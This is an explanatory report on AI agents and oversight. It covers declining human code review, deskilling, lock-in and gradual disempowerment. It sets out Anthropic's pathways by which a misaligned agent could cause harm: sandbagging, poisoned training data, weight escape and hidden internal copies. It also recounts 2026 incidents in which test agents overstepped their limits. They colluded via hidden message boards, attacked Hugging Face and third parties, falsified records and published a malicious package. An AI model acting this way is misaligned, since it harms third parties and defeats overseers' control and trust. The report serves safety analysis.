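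| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they adopted AI tools with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their more cautious estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

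The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the percentages in the table, reviewers wrote comments on more of them than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they still fell behind, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewer overload fits these figures better than misplaced trust in AI's code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers were about equally likely to look at either kind, but they wrote about 9 percent more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20 percent longer over them. The company kept pace by sending more work to automated review, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

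The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since people would probably have reverted more changes if a lot of the code were broken.

The fall in reverts as a share of pull requests is much weaker evidence that quality held up. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but other pull requests rose faster. People also have to notice a fault before they can revert it. If hidden faults doubled while people noticed half as large a share of them, the number of reverts would not change. And a mistake in the year-end tax forms would not show up within 14 days. He et al. similarly say that reverts and quick fixes miss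 many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, so the study cannot rule out a decline in quality.

The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that had no traceable AI involvement, and this share did not fall over time. The rate for changes with traceable AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

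*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Both findings can be true because a study of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody reviewed.

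### Skills that fade or never form

Reading every line helps only if the reader can recognise a fault. Suppose the payroll engineers still read all of the agent's changes but, after years of writing little code themselves, catch 40 percent of the bugs instead of 80. The share of bugs that reaches customers triples, from 20 percent to 60, even though the engineers spend as many hours on review. Harmful changes that a misaligned agent made on purpose would also get through three times as often, if they were equally hard to spot. And if the company had to switch the agent off, the people taking over its work would be out of practice.

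The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could examine how the doctors performed without it.

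The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

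The software may not have caused the fall, because this was a before-and-after comparison and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. Busier doctors might find fewer growths, and the new patients might have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences but could not adjust for everything. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

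Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths, and another in which doctors were worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. Attention may return within days once the software is removed, whereas a lost skill would take longer to relearn.

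*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the software.

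Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. But their own trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Less experienced doctors would also normally improve over a study lasting many months, which could hide some loss of skill.

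Other evidence from the same field is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study of doctors using such software, treats the study's results as reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study.

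People who never learn a skill are a separate problem, which is easier to test in an experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI chat assistant. The tasks used Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, and they had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs.

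Because the programmers were randomly assigned, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it addresses a narrower question. The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a month or closed after a second project. They were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. The experiment also measured learning, not whether they lost knowledge they already had. Anthropic paid for part of this work through a fellowship and employs Tamkin. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

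Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the gap may reflect existing differences between them. Shen and Tamkin reasonably expect a greater loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this.

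In the researchers' first trial run, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did so after stricter warnings. These were paid online workers with little reason to learn Trio, but an employer that wants staff to practise without the agent could have the same problem.

### When switching off costs too much

*Lock-in* is when an organisation could stop using something but would find it too expensive. It can develop through a series of sensible decisions. The payroll company first uses its agent alongside its engineers. When two engineers leave, it doesn't replace them. It then promises customers faster fixes, because the agent can deliver them, and builds other software that needs the agent's output. After two years, nobody at the company has run the old process, and some customer contracts depend on the new one.

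Dependence on an agent raises the amount of evidence a company needs before it will act on a suspicion. Suppose a fault in the agent would cost $2 million if left alone, and switching the agent off for a week costs $20,000. If the company considers only the money, it should switch the agent off once it believes the chance of a fault is above 1 percent. If the company has reorganised around the agent and switching it off now costs $1 million, it should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. Early signs of misalignment are likely to be ambiguous, such as a disabled test that might be a mistake. A company that would have switched the agent off to investigate a 10 percent chance of a fault before the reorganisation will now keep it running, which gives a misaligned agent longer to do damage.

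The study by He and colleagues suggests how dependence begins, although it was not designed to measure lock-in. By April 2026, AI contributed to about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, and its code had grown from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million since 2024. Reviewers would need to comment on nearly twice as many changes as before to keep the share with a written human comment the same. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company did not try to stop using AI, so the study does not show how hard stopping would be.

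The company stopped using its earlier coding tool, Cursor, in February 2026, after most of its developers' AI use had moved to Claude Code, and output kept rising. Replacing one agent with another may therefore be fairly easy even when going back to people is not. Being able to switch helps if a supplier fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if the replacement makes the same mistakes, as different models often do.

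Companies can slow the loss of their ability to check and replace agents. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads any more. A payroll company could also run one small customer's payroll without the agent each quarter and record how long it takes. A rise from one day to six would suggest that the agent has become harder to replace, which the company's merge counts don't measure.

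### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If people produce 90 percent of a country's output, a general strike stops most of its economy, so the government has good reason to avoid one. The government could ignore the same strike if machines produced that share.

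Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human labour and judgment, institutions will depend less on people and so have less reason to serve them. They expect the effects to reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing politics, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue may write rules that favour them. AI that produces much of the news and entertainment could also change what people ask of companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system plots against them, each replacement is sensible and legal, and the systems do exactly what their owners want. They regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe.

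People could still vote for governments that tax AI companies, require human officials for certain decisions or ban some uses, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that formal controls such as voting also weaken, because they depend on a political system that AI is changing. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind one that doesn't, which makes restrictions harder to keep. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they keep their pensions and a great deal of political influence, which suggests that people can keep political power when their labour isn't needed. The example isn't conclusive, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and no democracy has yet had an electorate whose labour it didn't need.

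States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might happen when a government needs its people less. Many of them depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say in government. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people's taxes less, at least if they are already in place. Norway still needs its people to staff its government and most of its economy, though, so its example tests only part of the argument.

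Others object that adoption is slow. The company in He and colleagues' study had no limits on its AI budgets and still took ten months to double its output, with little gain in its older code. An entire economy would presumably take much longer, which would give people time to notice and respond. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on speed. A slow change may never produce a crisis that makes people act, and human review at that company fell by 21 percentage points without any obvious disaster to stop the decline.

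Nobody has measured a loss of political influence caused by AI, so this remains a forecast, unlike the decline in code review or the lower quiz scores. Researchers could watch for signs such as a falling share of government revenue from taxes on wages, or a growing number of official decisions that no person reviews. A drop in the tax share would be hard to interpret, because it can have other causes and because a government may keep serving people whose taxes it no longer needs.

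## How could a misaligned agent turn trusted access into lasting harm?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, but a misaligned agent could cause lasting harm much sooner, without overpowering anyone. Suppose an AI developer asks an agent to test a new safeguard, and the agent reports that the safeguard works when it doesn't. The false report causes no immediate harm, but the developer now relies on a safeguard that may fail against a more powerful model. This is the danger of *early misalignment*, meaning misalignment in systems that already have trusted access to important work but cannot yet overpower human control.

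Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes eight pathways by which a misaligned agent could do harm. Each leads to a result, such as misleading safety research or a hidden weakness in a company's code, that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

### Hidden goals, rare triggers and honest mistakes

The agent that tested the safeguard could have reported a false result for several reasons. It might have a stable hidden goal, such as keeping safeguards weak, and look for ways to advance that goal in all its work. It might behave well almost everywhere but act on a dangerous aim in some unusual situation. Or it might have made a mistake in its test code.

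The developer sees the same false result whether the agent has a hidden goal, is misaligned only in some contexts, or has made an honest mistake. An agent with a hidden goal would try to protect that result from later checks, and would adapt if the developer changed its procedures. An agent misaligned only in some contexts would not pursue or conceal its aim in others, so a second test on another day might give the right answer. An agent that had made an honest mistake would probably help find it. The forum post *When is misalignment just a bug* argues that misalignment and ordinary software bugs overlap a great deal, but that strategic deception is not like a bug.

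A rare trigger is more dangerous if it tends to coincide with a chance to do serious damage. Suppose a model has 100 million interactions a year. One in a million triggers a dangerous aim, and one in 10,000 offers a real opportunity to act on it. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once a century. But if only real opportunities trigger the aim, they will coincide about 100 times a year.

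In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected such coincidences to be rare but possible. Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report. He points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or the prospect of a large gain. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind.

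The August report also separated coherent misalignment from pervasive misalignment, which the February report had largely combined. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is *coherent* if the model is pursuing some goal, whether or not the misalignment is also pervasive. For example, a model that pursues a goal only when it can edit its successor's training code is coherently misaligned, but only in that context. Flattering every user is a pervasive fault that need not involve a goal.

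Anthropic has also changed how it treats mistakes. Its February report did not exclude "honest mistakes", but its April and August reports did. The April report still covered the harmful side effects of misaligned actions, even unintended ones. Because the company's policy still covers inadvertent sabotage, an honest mistake that ruined important safety research could fit the policy's description of the danger but fall outside the assessment.

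### How training can produce misalignment

A developer first trains a model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. In *post-training*, it then shapes the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. In April, Anthropic listed five ways in which these stages could produce a misaligned model:

- *Direct misalignment*: training rewards the bad behaviour itself. A coding model might learn to write in the answers that a test expects, without solving the problem, and then do the same for users.
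- *Emergent misalignment*: training rewards a fairly minor fault, which then generalises into different and possibly more dangerous behaviour.
- *Pretraining misalignment*: the model picks up a bad pattern from its original text, and later training does not suppress it enough. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models, acting as agents, have resorted to blackmail.
- *Proxy misalignment*: each training example looks harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson. Rewards for long-range planning could in theory lead a model to seek power, even if all its training tasks had harmless aims.
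- *Deceptive alignment*: the model already has a hidden goal and deliberately behaves well during training, so training does not remove the goal.

Anthropic expected pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe, because it saw no reason for them to produce a consistent, strategic or covert aim. In February, it said the main way it could foresee a model developing stable hidden goals in the near future began with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. If training rewards enough tricks, the model might generalise from cheating on tests to pursuing dangerous goals elsewhere.

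Anthropic has tried to create misaligned models. According to the February report, one such model misbehaved in some settings and not in others, so Anthropic described it as having a general tendency to misbehave rather than a single hidden goal. In another project, researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop it from readily confessing that objective. These results suggest that scattered bad behaviour is easier to produce than a stable secret goal. But most of the models in these studies were much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said in April that this significantly limited its confidence that the findings would carry over.

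Rare triggers may be hard for testers to find. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode on Owain Evans's work describes models that can pass standard safety tests and still have a hidden trigger. In one example, the trigger was a mention of the sea, which testers would be unlikely to try by chance. However, a trigger that arbitrary would also be unlikely to coincide with a good opportunity for sabotage.

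### How often, and with how much skill

In February, Anthropic rated each pathway for Claude Opus 4.6 by *frequency* (how often the model would have to act against its developer's intentions) and *complexity* (how difficult the hardest of those actions would be). It described these judgments as its "rough sense".

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak effort across safety research | High | Low |
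| Targeted tampering with safety research | Low | High |
| Code weaknesses that help later models | Low | High |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Escape to outside computers | Low | High |
| Lasting unapproved operation inside the company | Moderate | High |
| Tampering with research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied |
| Skewed decisions in major governments | High | Moderate |

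The more harmful actions an agent needs to take, the more chances somebody has to notice. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each harmful action, an agent that needs three actions has a 97 percent chance of completing them unnoticed, while an agent that needs 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. Anthropic argued that it might need to catch only a handful of unambiguous attempts before it withdrew a model from important work or monitored it much more closely. That argument is stronger for obvious attacks than for deliberately mediocre work, because people can notice poor work many times without suspecting sabotage.

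In April, Anthropic dropped the last two pathways because only a small number of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. The August report restored them and replaced the February report's term "sabotage" with "undermining". It also separately analysed misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for example by tampering with training data.

### Weak or corrupted safety research

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing worse than one can. An agent that sandbagged in safety research might write buggy code, spend time on unpromising ideas or draw false conclusions. Each instance would be easy but do little damage, so the agent would have to sandbag across a great deal of work to do serious harm. In February, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time it needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all the critical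 work. But it expected human involvement to provide less protection as it automated more of its safety research.

Even a fourfold delay could matter. A safeguard that should take three months would take a year, and a model due in six months would arrive without it. The developer could hold back the model until the safeguard was ready, but only if it knew the safeguard mattered and was willing to wait.

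Targeted tampering takes fewer actions but much more skill. The agent would have to find a result that an important decision depends on and change that result without anyone noticing. Anthropic said it tries not to rely too heavily on any one experiment, and that it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the tampering reasonably quickly.

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its monitoring system catches harmful changes to code. An agent builds the test and analyses the results. The system catches 60 percent of harmful changes, but the agent reports 95 percent. The developer therefore lets its next model edit training code without human review. If that model is misaligned and makes ten harmful changes, the developer would expect the system to miss one at most, but on average it will miss four.

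If someone discovers the false figure a week later, the developer can repeat the test and keep the human reviewers. If no one discovers it for a year, the new model may have written code and data for its own successor, and perhaps helped to test that successor's safety. The developer would then have to recheck all that work, and its engineers might be out of practice. Further experiments would help only if they were independent of the first. Three teams that all used the agent's test code would probably get the same wrong answer.

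Anthropic focused on use within its own company because its models are likely to receive powerful access there first, and large amounts of computing power are easier to reach. It also thought that internal use was where goals such as self-preservation were most likely to come up and where sabotage could most affect the future course of AI.

### Help for later models

An agent could leave a security weakness in a developer's code that a later misaligned model could use. Anthropic judged that this would take few actions but great skill, because the weakness would have to be much easier for later models to find than for people, and more useful than the flaws already in the code. If the later models were far more capable than people, they probably wouldn't need the help. This pathway therefore matters most for later models that could exploit a planted weakness but would struggle without one.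 An engineer can remove the weakness once someone finds it, but that does not undo anything a model has already done with it.

Agents that write or edit training data could influence their successors more directly. A misaligned agent could add examples that lead the next model to pursue a particular aim in certain situations. A single session would not produce enough data, so the agent would have to act repeatedly or also tamper with something else. The effect would also have to survive the rest of the new model's training and any better checks the developer had introduced by then.

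Evans's work also includes experiments on *subliminal learning*, which show that models can pass on traits through data that looks meaningless. A model trained to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. Qureshi notes that the effect was strongest when both models were built from the same base model. That makes the finding relevant to companies that use one model to write training data for a closely related one.

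But a preference for owls is very different from a dangerous goal. Anthropic did not expect poisoning too subtle to detect to cause acute harm, because the poisoned data would have to compete with ordinary training on clean data. A developer that found poisoned data could retrain the model without it. If the poisoned model had already written data for its successor, the developer might have to retrain both models.

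### Escape and unapproved operation

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In the escape pathway, an agent copies a model's weights to outside computers and keeps the copy running there without the developer's safeguards. The escape would take only a few actions, but they would be difficult and highly suspicious. To keep running afterwards, the model would have to pay for or steal computing power and solve many other problems, some of which Opus 4.6 probably couldn't solve.

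Nobody can reliably recall weights once they have left the company. Even if the escaped model soon ran out of money, criminals might steal its weights from a poorly protected server. Anthropic nevertheless thought in February that the potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm was lower than for most of the other pathways. One reason to agree is that an escaped model loses its trusted role in the company's research. Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the August version of this argument. He saw no reason to assume that harm would be limited after an escape by Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's released models.

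In the second pathway of this pair, the agent starts a copy of itself on the company's own systems with weaker safeguards, and the copy keeps working unmonitored for a long time. This requires a moderate number of difficult actions, because the copy would have to do useful work without revealing itself. It is easier to reverse than an escape, because the company can stop the copy as soon as it finds it. But Anthropic thought that even one successful launch could have serious consequences, because the copy would be close to the company's code, data and research and could use its time to pursue the other pathways. In August the company singled out these two pathways as the most likely routes to irreversible harm from internal use.

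### Other developers and governments

An agent that works for another AI developer could do the same kinds of harm there, so the frequency and skill required vary with the method. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to build competing frontier models, but says privacy limits its ability to enforce this. It is also much less able to monitor agents at another company. How reversible the harm was would depend mainly on how quickly that company noticed it.

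Anthropic's main concern about the use of models in governments was that a model could influence important decisions by shaping the information officials receive. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies admit outside safety inspectors. Over six months, officials use an agent to summarise 2,000 public submissions and draft 60 briefings. The agent regularly gives more space to the companies' objections than to the evidence for inspections. Every statement in the briefings is true, and an official who read only one briefing could see its emphasis as a matter of judgment. The minister drops the proposal, and a company later releases a dangerous model that inspectors might have stopped.

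One slanted briefing would probably change little, because the minister also hears from advisers, companies and the press. The agent would have to slant many briefings in the same direction, though no single one would require exceptional skill. Anthropic relied heavily on this need for repetition when it reasoned that a model without consistent goals or tendencies of this kind was unlikely to skew government decisions.

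A consistent bias could have the same effect without any plan. If training had biased a model in favour of AI companies, the model could skew all 60 briefings. Anthropic anecdotally noticed a similar bias in its automated tests, where models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other frontier developers. Anthropic did not consider this a tendency towards sabotage, and nothing suggests that it has affected a government decision. But an official who used such a model to compare AI companies would have reason to check its work.

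Even if the government introduced inspections later, they could not undo harm from a model that a company had already released. The slant might also be harder to discover than a false experimental result, because engineers can rerun a test and compare the numbers, whereas an official would have to reread the submissions and judge how much space each argument deserved.

Anthropic considered this pathway less pressing in early 2026 because governments adopt new technology cautiously and would probably use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic does. It still believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk outside frontier AI developers. The risk could grow if officials came to rely on agents as heavily as AI researchers do. Anthropic also has a limited view of how governments use its models, which makes realistic testing in advance harder.

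A similar danger could come from people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how leaders of AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or how heads of government could replace officials and soldiers with loyal AI systems. Such a system would do what one person wanted while betraying everyone else who relied on it. Because someone would have chosen to make it loyal, a test for accidental misalignment might not be designed to detect that loyalty.

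### Do small shortcuts suffice?

Several pathways to lasting harm seem to require an agent with a persistent goal. For example, an agent is unlikely to keep itself running outside the company by accident. But an agent can corrupt a safety research experiment without such a goal, by trying too hard to finish its task. Anthropic found that on difficult tasks, Opus 4.6, like other recent models, sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or responded unexpectedly.

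Anthropic thought that most of the misbehaviour it had seen was overeagerness or pursuing users' goals too aggressively, and that such failures were unlikely to contribute to any of the eight pathways. That is reasonable for most tasks, but Anthropic's description of sandbagging includes reporting fake data, and a fake result would mislead a safety team that trusted it, whatever the agent's reason for inventing it.

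Small shortcuts are most dangerous when they all push in the same direction. Suppose a developer runs 200 safety experiments, and each has a random error of about 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is only about 0.7 points. But if agents also make every result look two points safer, because the people they work for tend to welcome good news, the average will be about two points too favourable, and running more experiments will not fix it. An error that small would change few decisions, but it could matter if the true result was just below a strict safety threshold.

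Actions serving a hidden goal would be more dangerous than the same number of unplanned shortcuts, because the agent could choose where to do damage and try to prevent repairs. Most shortcuts would happen where they did little harm, and a developer might remove many of them by fixing one faulty reward. But developers have already observed shortcuts, while Anthropic found no evidence of a dangerous hidden goal in Opus 4.6.

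An agent can also drift towards harmful behaviour after training. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* describes *in-context reward hacking*, in which feedback during use pushes an agent towards results that have harmful side effects. For example, an agent that drafts safety summaries might see that managers approve the short, optimistic ones and send back the rest. Over a long session, it could learn to leave out bad news without ever planning to weaken safety.

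Mowshowitz criticises the August report for concentrating on intentional harm. His example is OpenAI, whose agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He thinks most of the damage in the events leading up to the attack was incidental, including the corruption of OpenAI's own training process. Anthropic's August definitions also cover unintended harm, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the pathways mostly describe deliberate acts, and a developer that looked only for those could overlook a shortcut that causes the same harm.

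### Slow routes and routes through many agents

The number of pathways has changed from the nine that METR (2025) counted in its review of Anthropic's pilot report to eight in February, six in April and eight in August. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that there were many other routes and that nobody deeply understood the full range. It claimed only that the listed pathways, together with others that the same measures would address, covered the vast majority of the relevant risk.

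Mowshowitz makes the good objection that pathways a developer has planned for are poor evidence about the ones it hasn't thought of. But some protections also work against dangers that nobody listed. For example, if an agent cannot edit the training code, it cannot damage that code through any pathway that depends on editing it, including those the developer never considered.

Very slow routes may be especially easy to miss. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over repeated interactions or when a model has long-term goals. Suppose an agent asks for one extra permission every month, each useful for its current task. After two years it has 24 more permissions, though nobody decided that it should have so much access. Anthropic took some comfort from its view that most pathways would take at least a few days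 to become irreversible. A slower route gives people more time to respond but, as with gradual disempowerment, they may never see a reason to act quickly.

Harm could also come from many agents acting together. Anthropic argued that a harmful plan would not spread easily among copies of its model, because the copies would have to communicate in ordinary text that people or monitoring systems could read. If hundreds of copies received the plan over a few days, somebody would probably notice. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that the copies could coordinate, at least where people or monitors do read the messages.

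It does not cover agents that behave alike without communicating. Suppose one copy of a model writes a change to the training code, a second reviews it and a third watches for suspicious behaviour. If the model has learned that skipping a slow safety test is acceptable, all three may let the change through, and there will be no message to intercept.

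## What have agents done without authorisation so far?

Anthropic argued that a harmful plan would not spread easily among hundreds of copies of a model, because somebody would probably notice their messages. In July 2026, a plan to attack an outside company spread among about 700 OpenAI agents in under two days. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after most of the agents had joined. People could have read most of the agents' messages and reasoning, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests in which this happened.

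This was the largest of several incidents that came to light in 2026. In most of them, an agent trying to finish a task used systems or information without permission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a *flag*. OpenAI ran the tests without the full set of safeguards it applies to its products, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

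OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both barriers failed. Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service and found a way onto the internet. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. They also took over a test application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

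Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. It had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board's messages, and the tests resumed. Within about a day, agents had set up a new board.

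Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

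The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how the flags had been obtained. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

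OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that agents were looking for solutions online, but the evidence is consistent with both accounts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions as the main motive for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

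Some agents did things that a wish to pass the test doesn't explain. They ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others, and wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. No agent alerted a human, and the researchers found only three to six that considered it.

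The investigation was only partly independent. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. The agreed scope did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack, and they warned that its summaries might be too charitable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The researchers found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

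### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 *transcripts* (records of what an agent wrote and did). It found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In all four, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise from the same outside supplier, in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

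- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them were security companies' scanners, but one leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
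- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In a later assessment of the first three incidents, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

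The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent.

In a second experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from 11 to 88 percent, but it carried on about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent. It stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the systems were real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

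These experiments don't settle what the model "knew". AI systems graded most of the results, and the replays began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more. The incidents also don't all have the same explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most replays. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

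### The British government's tests

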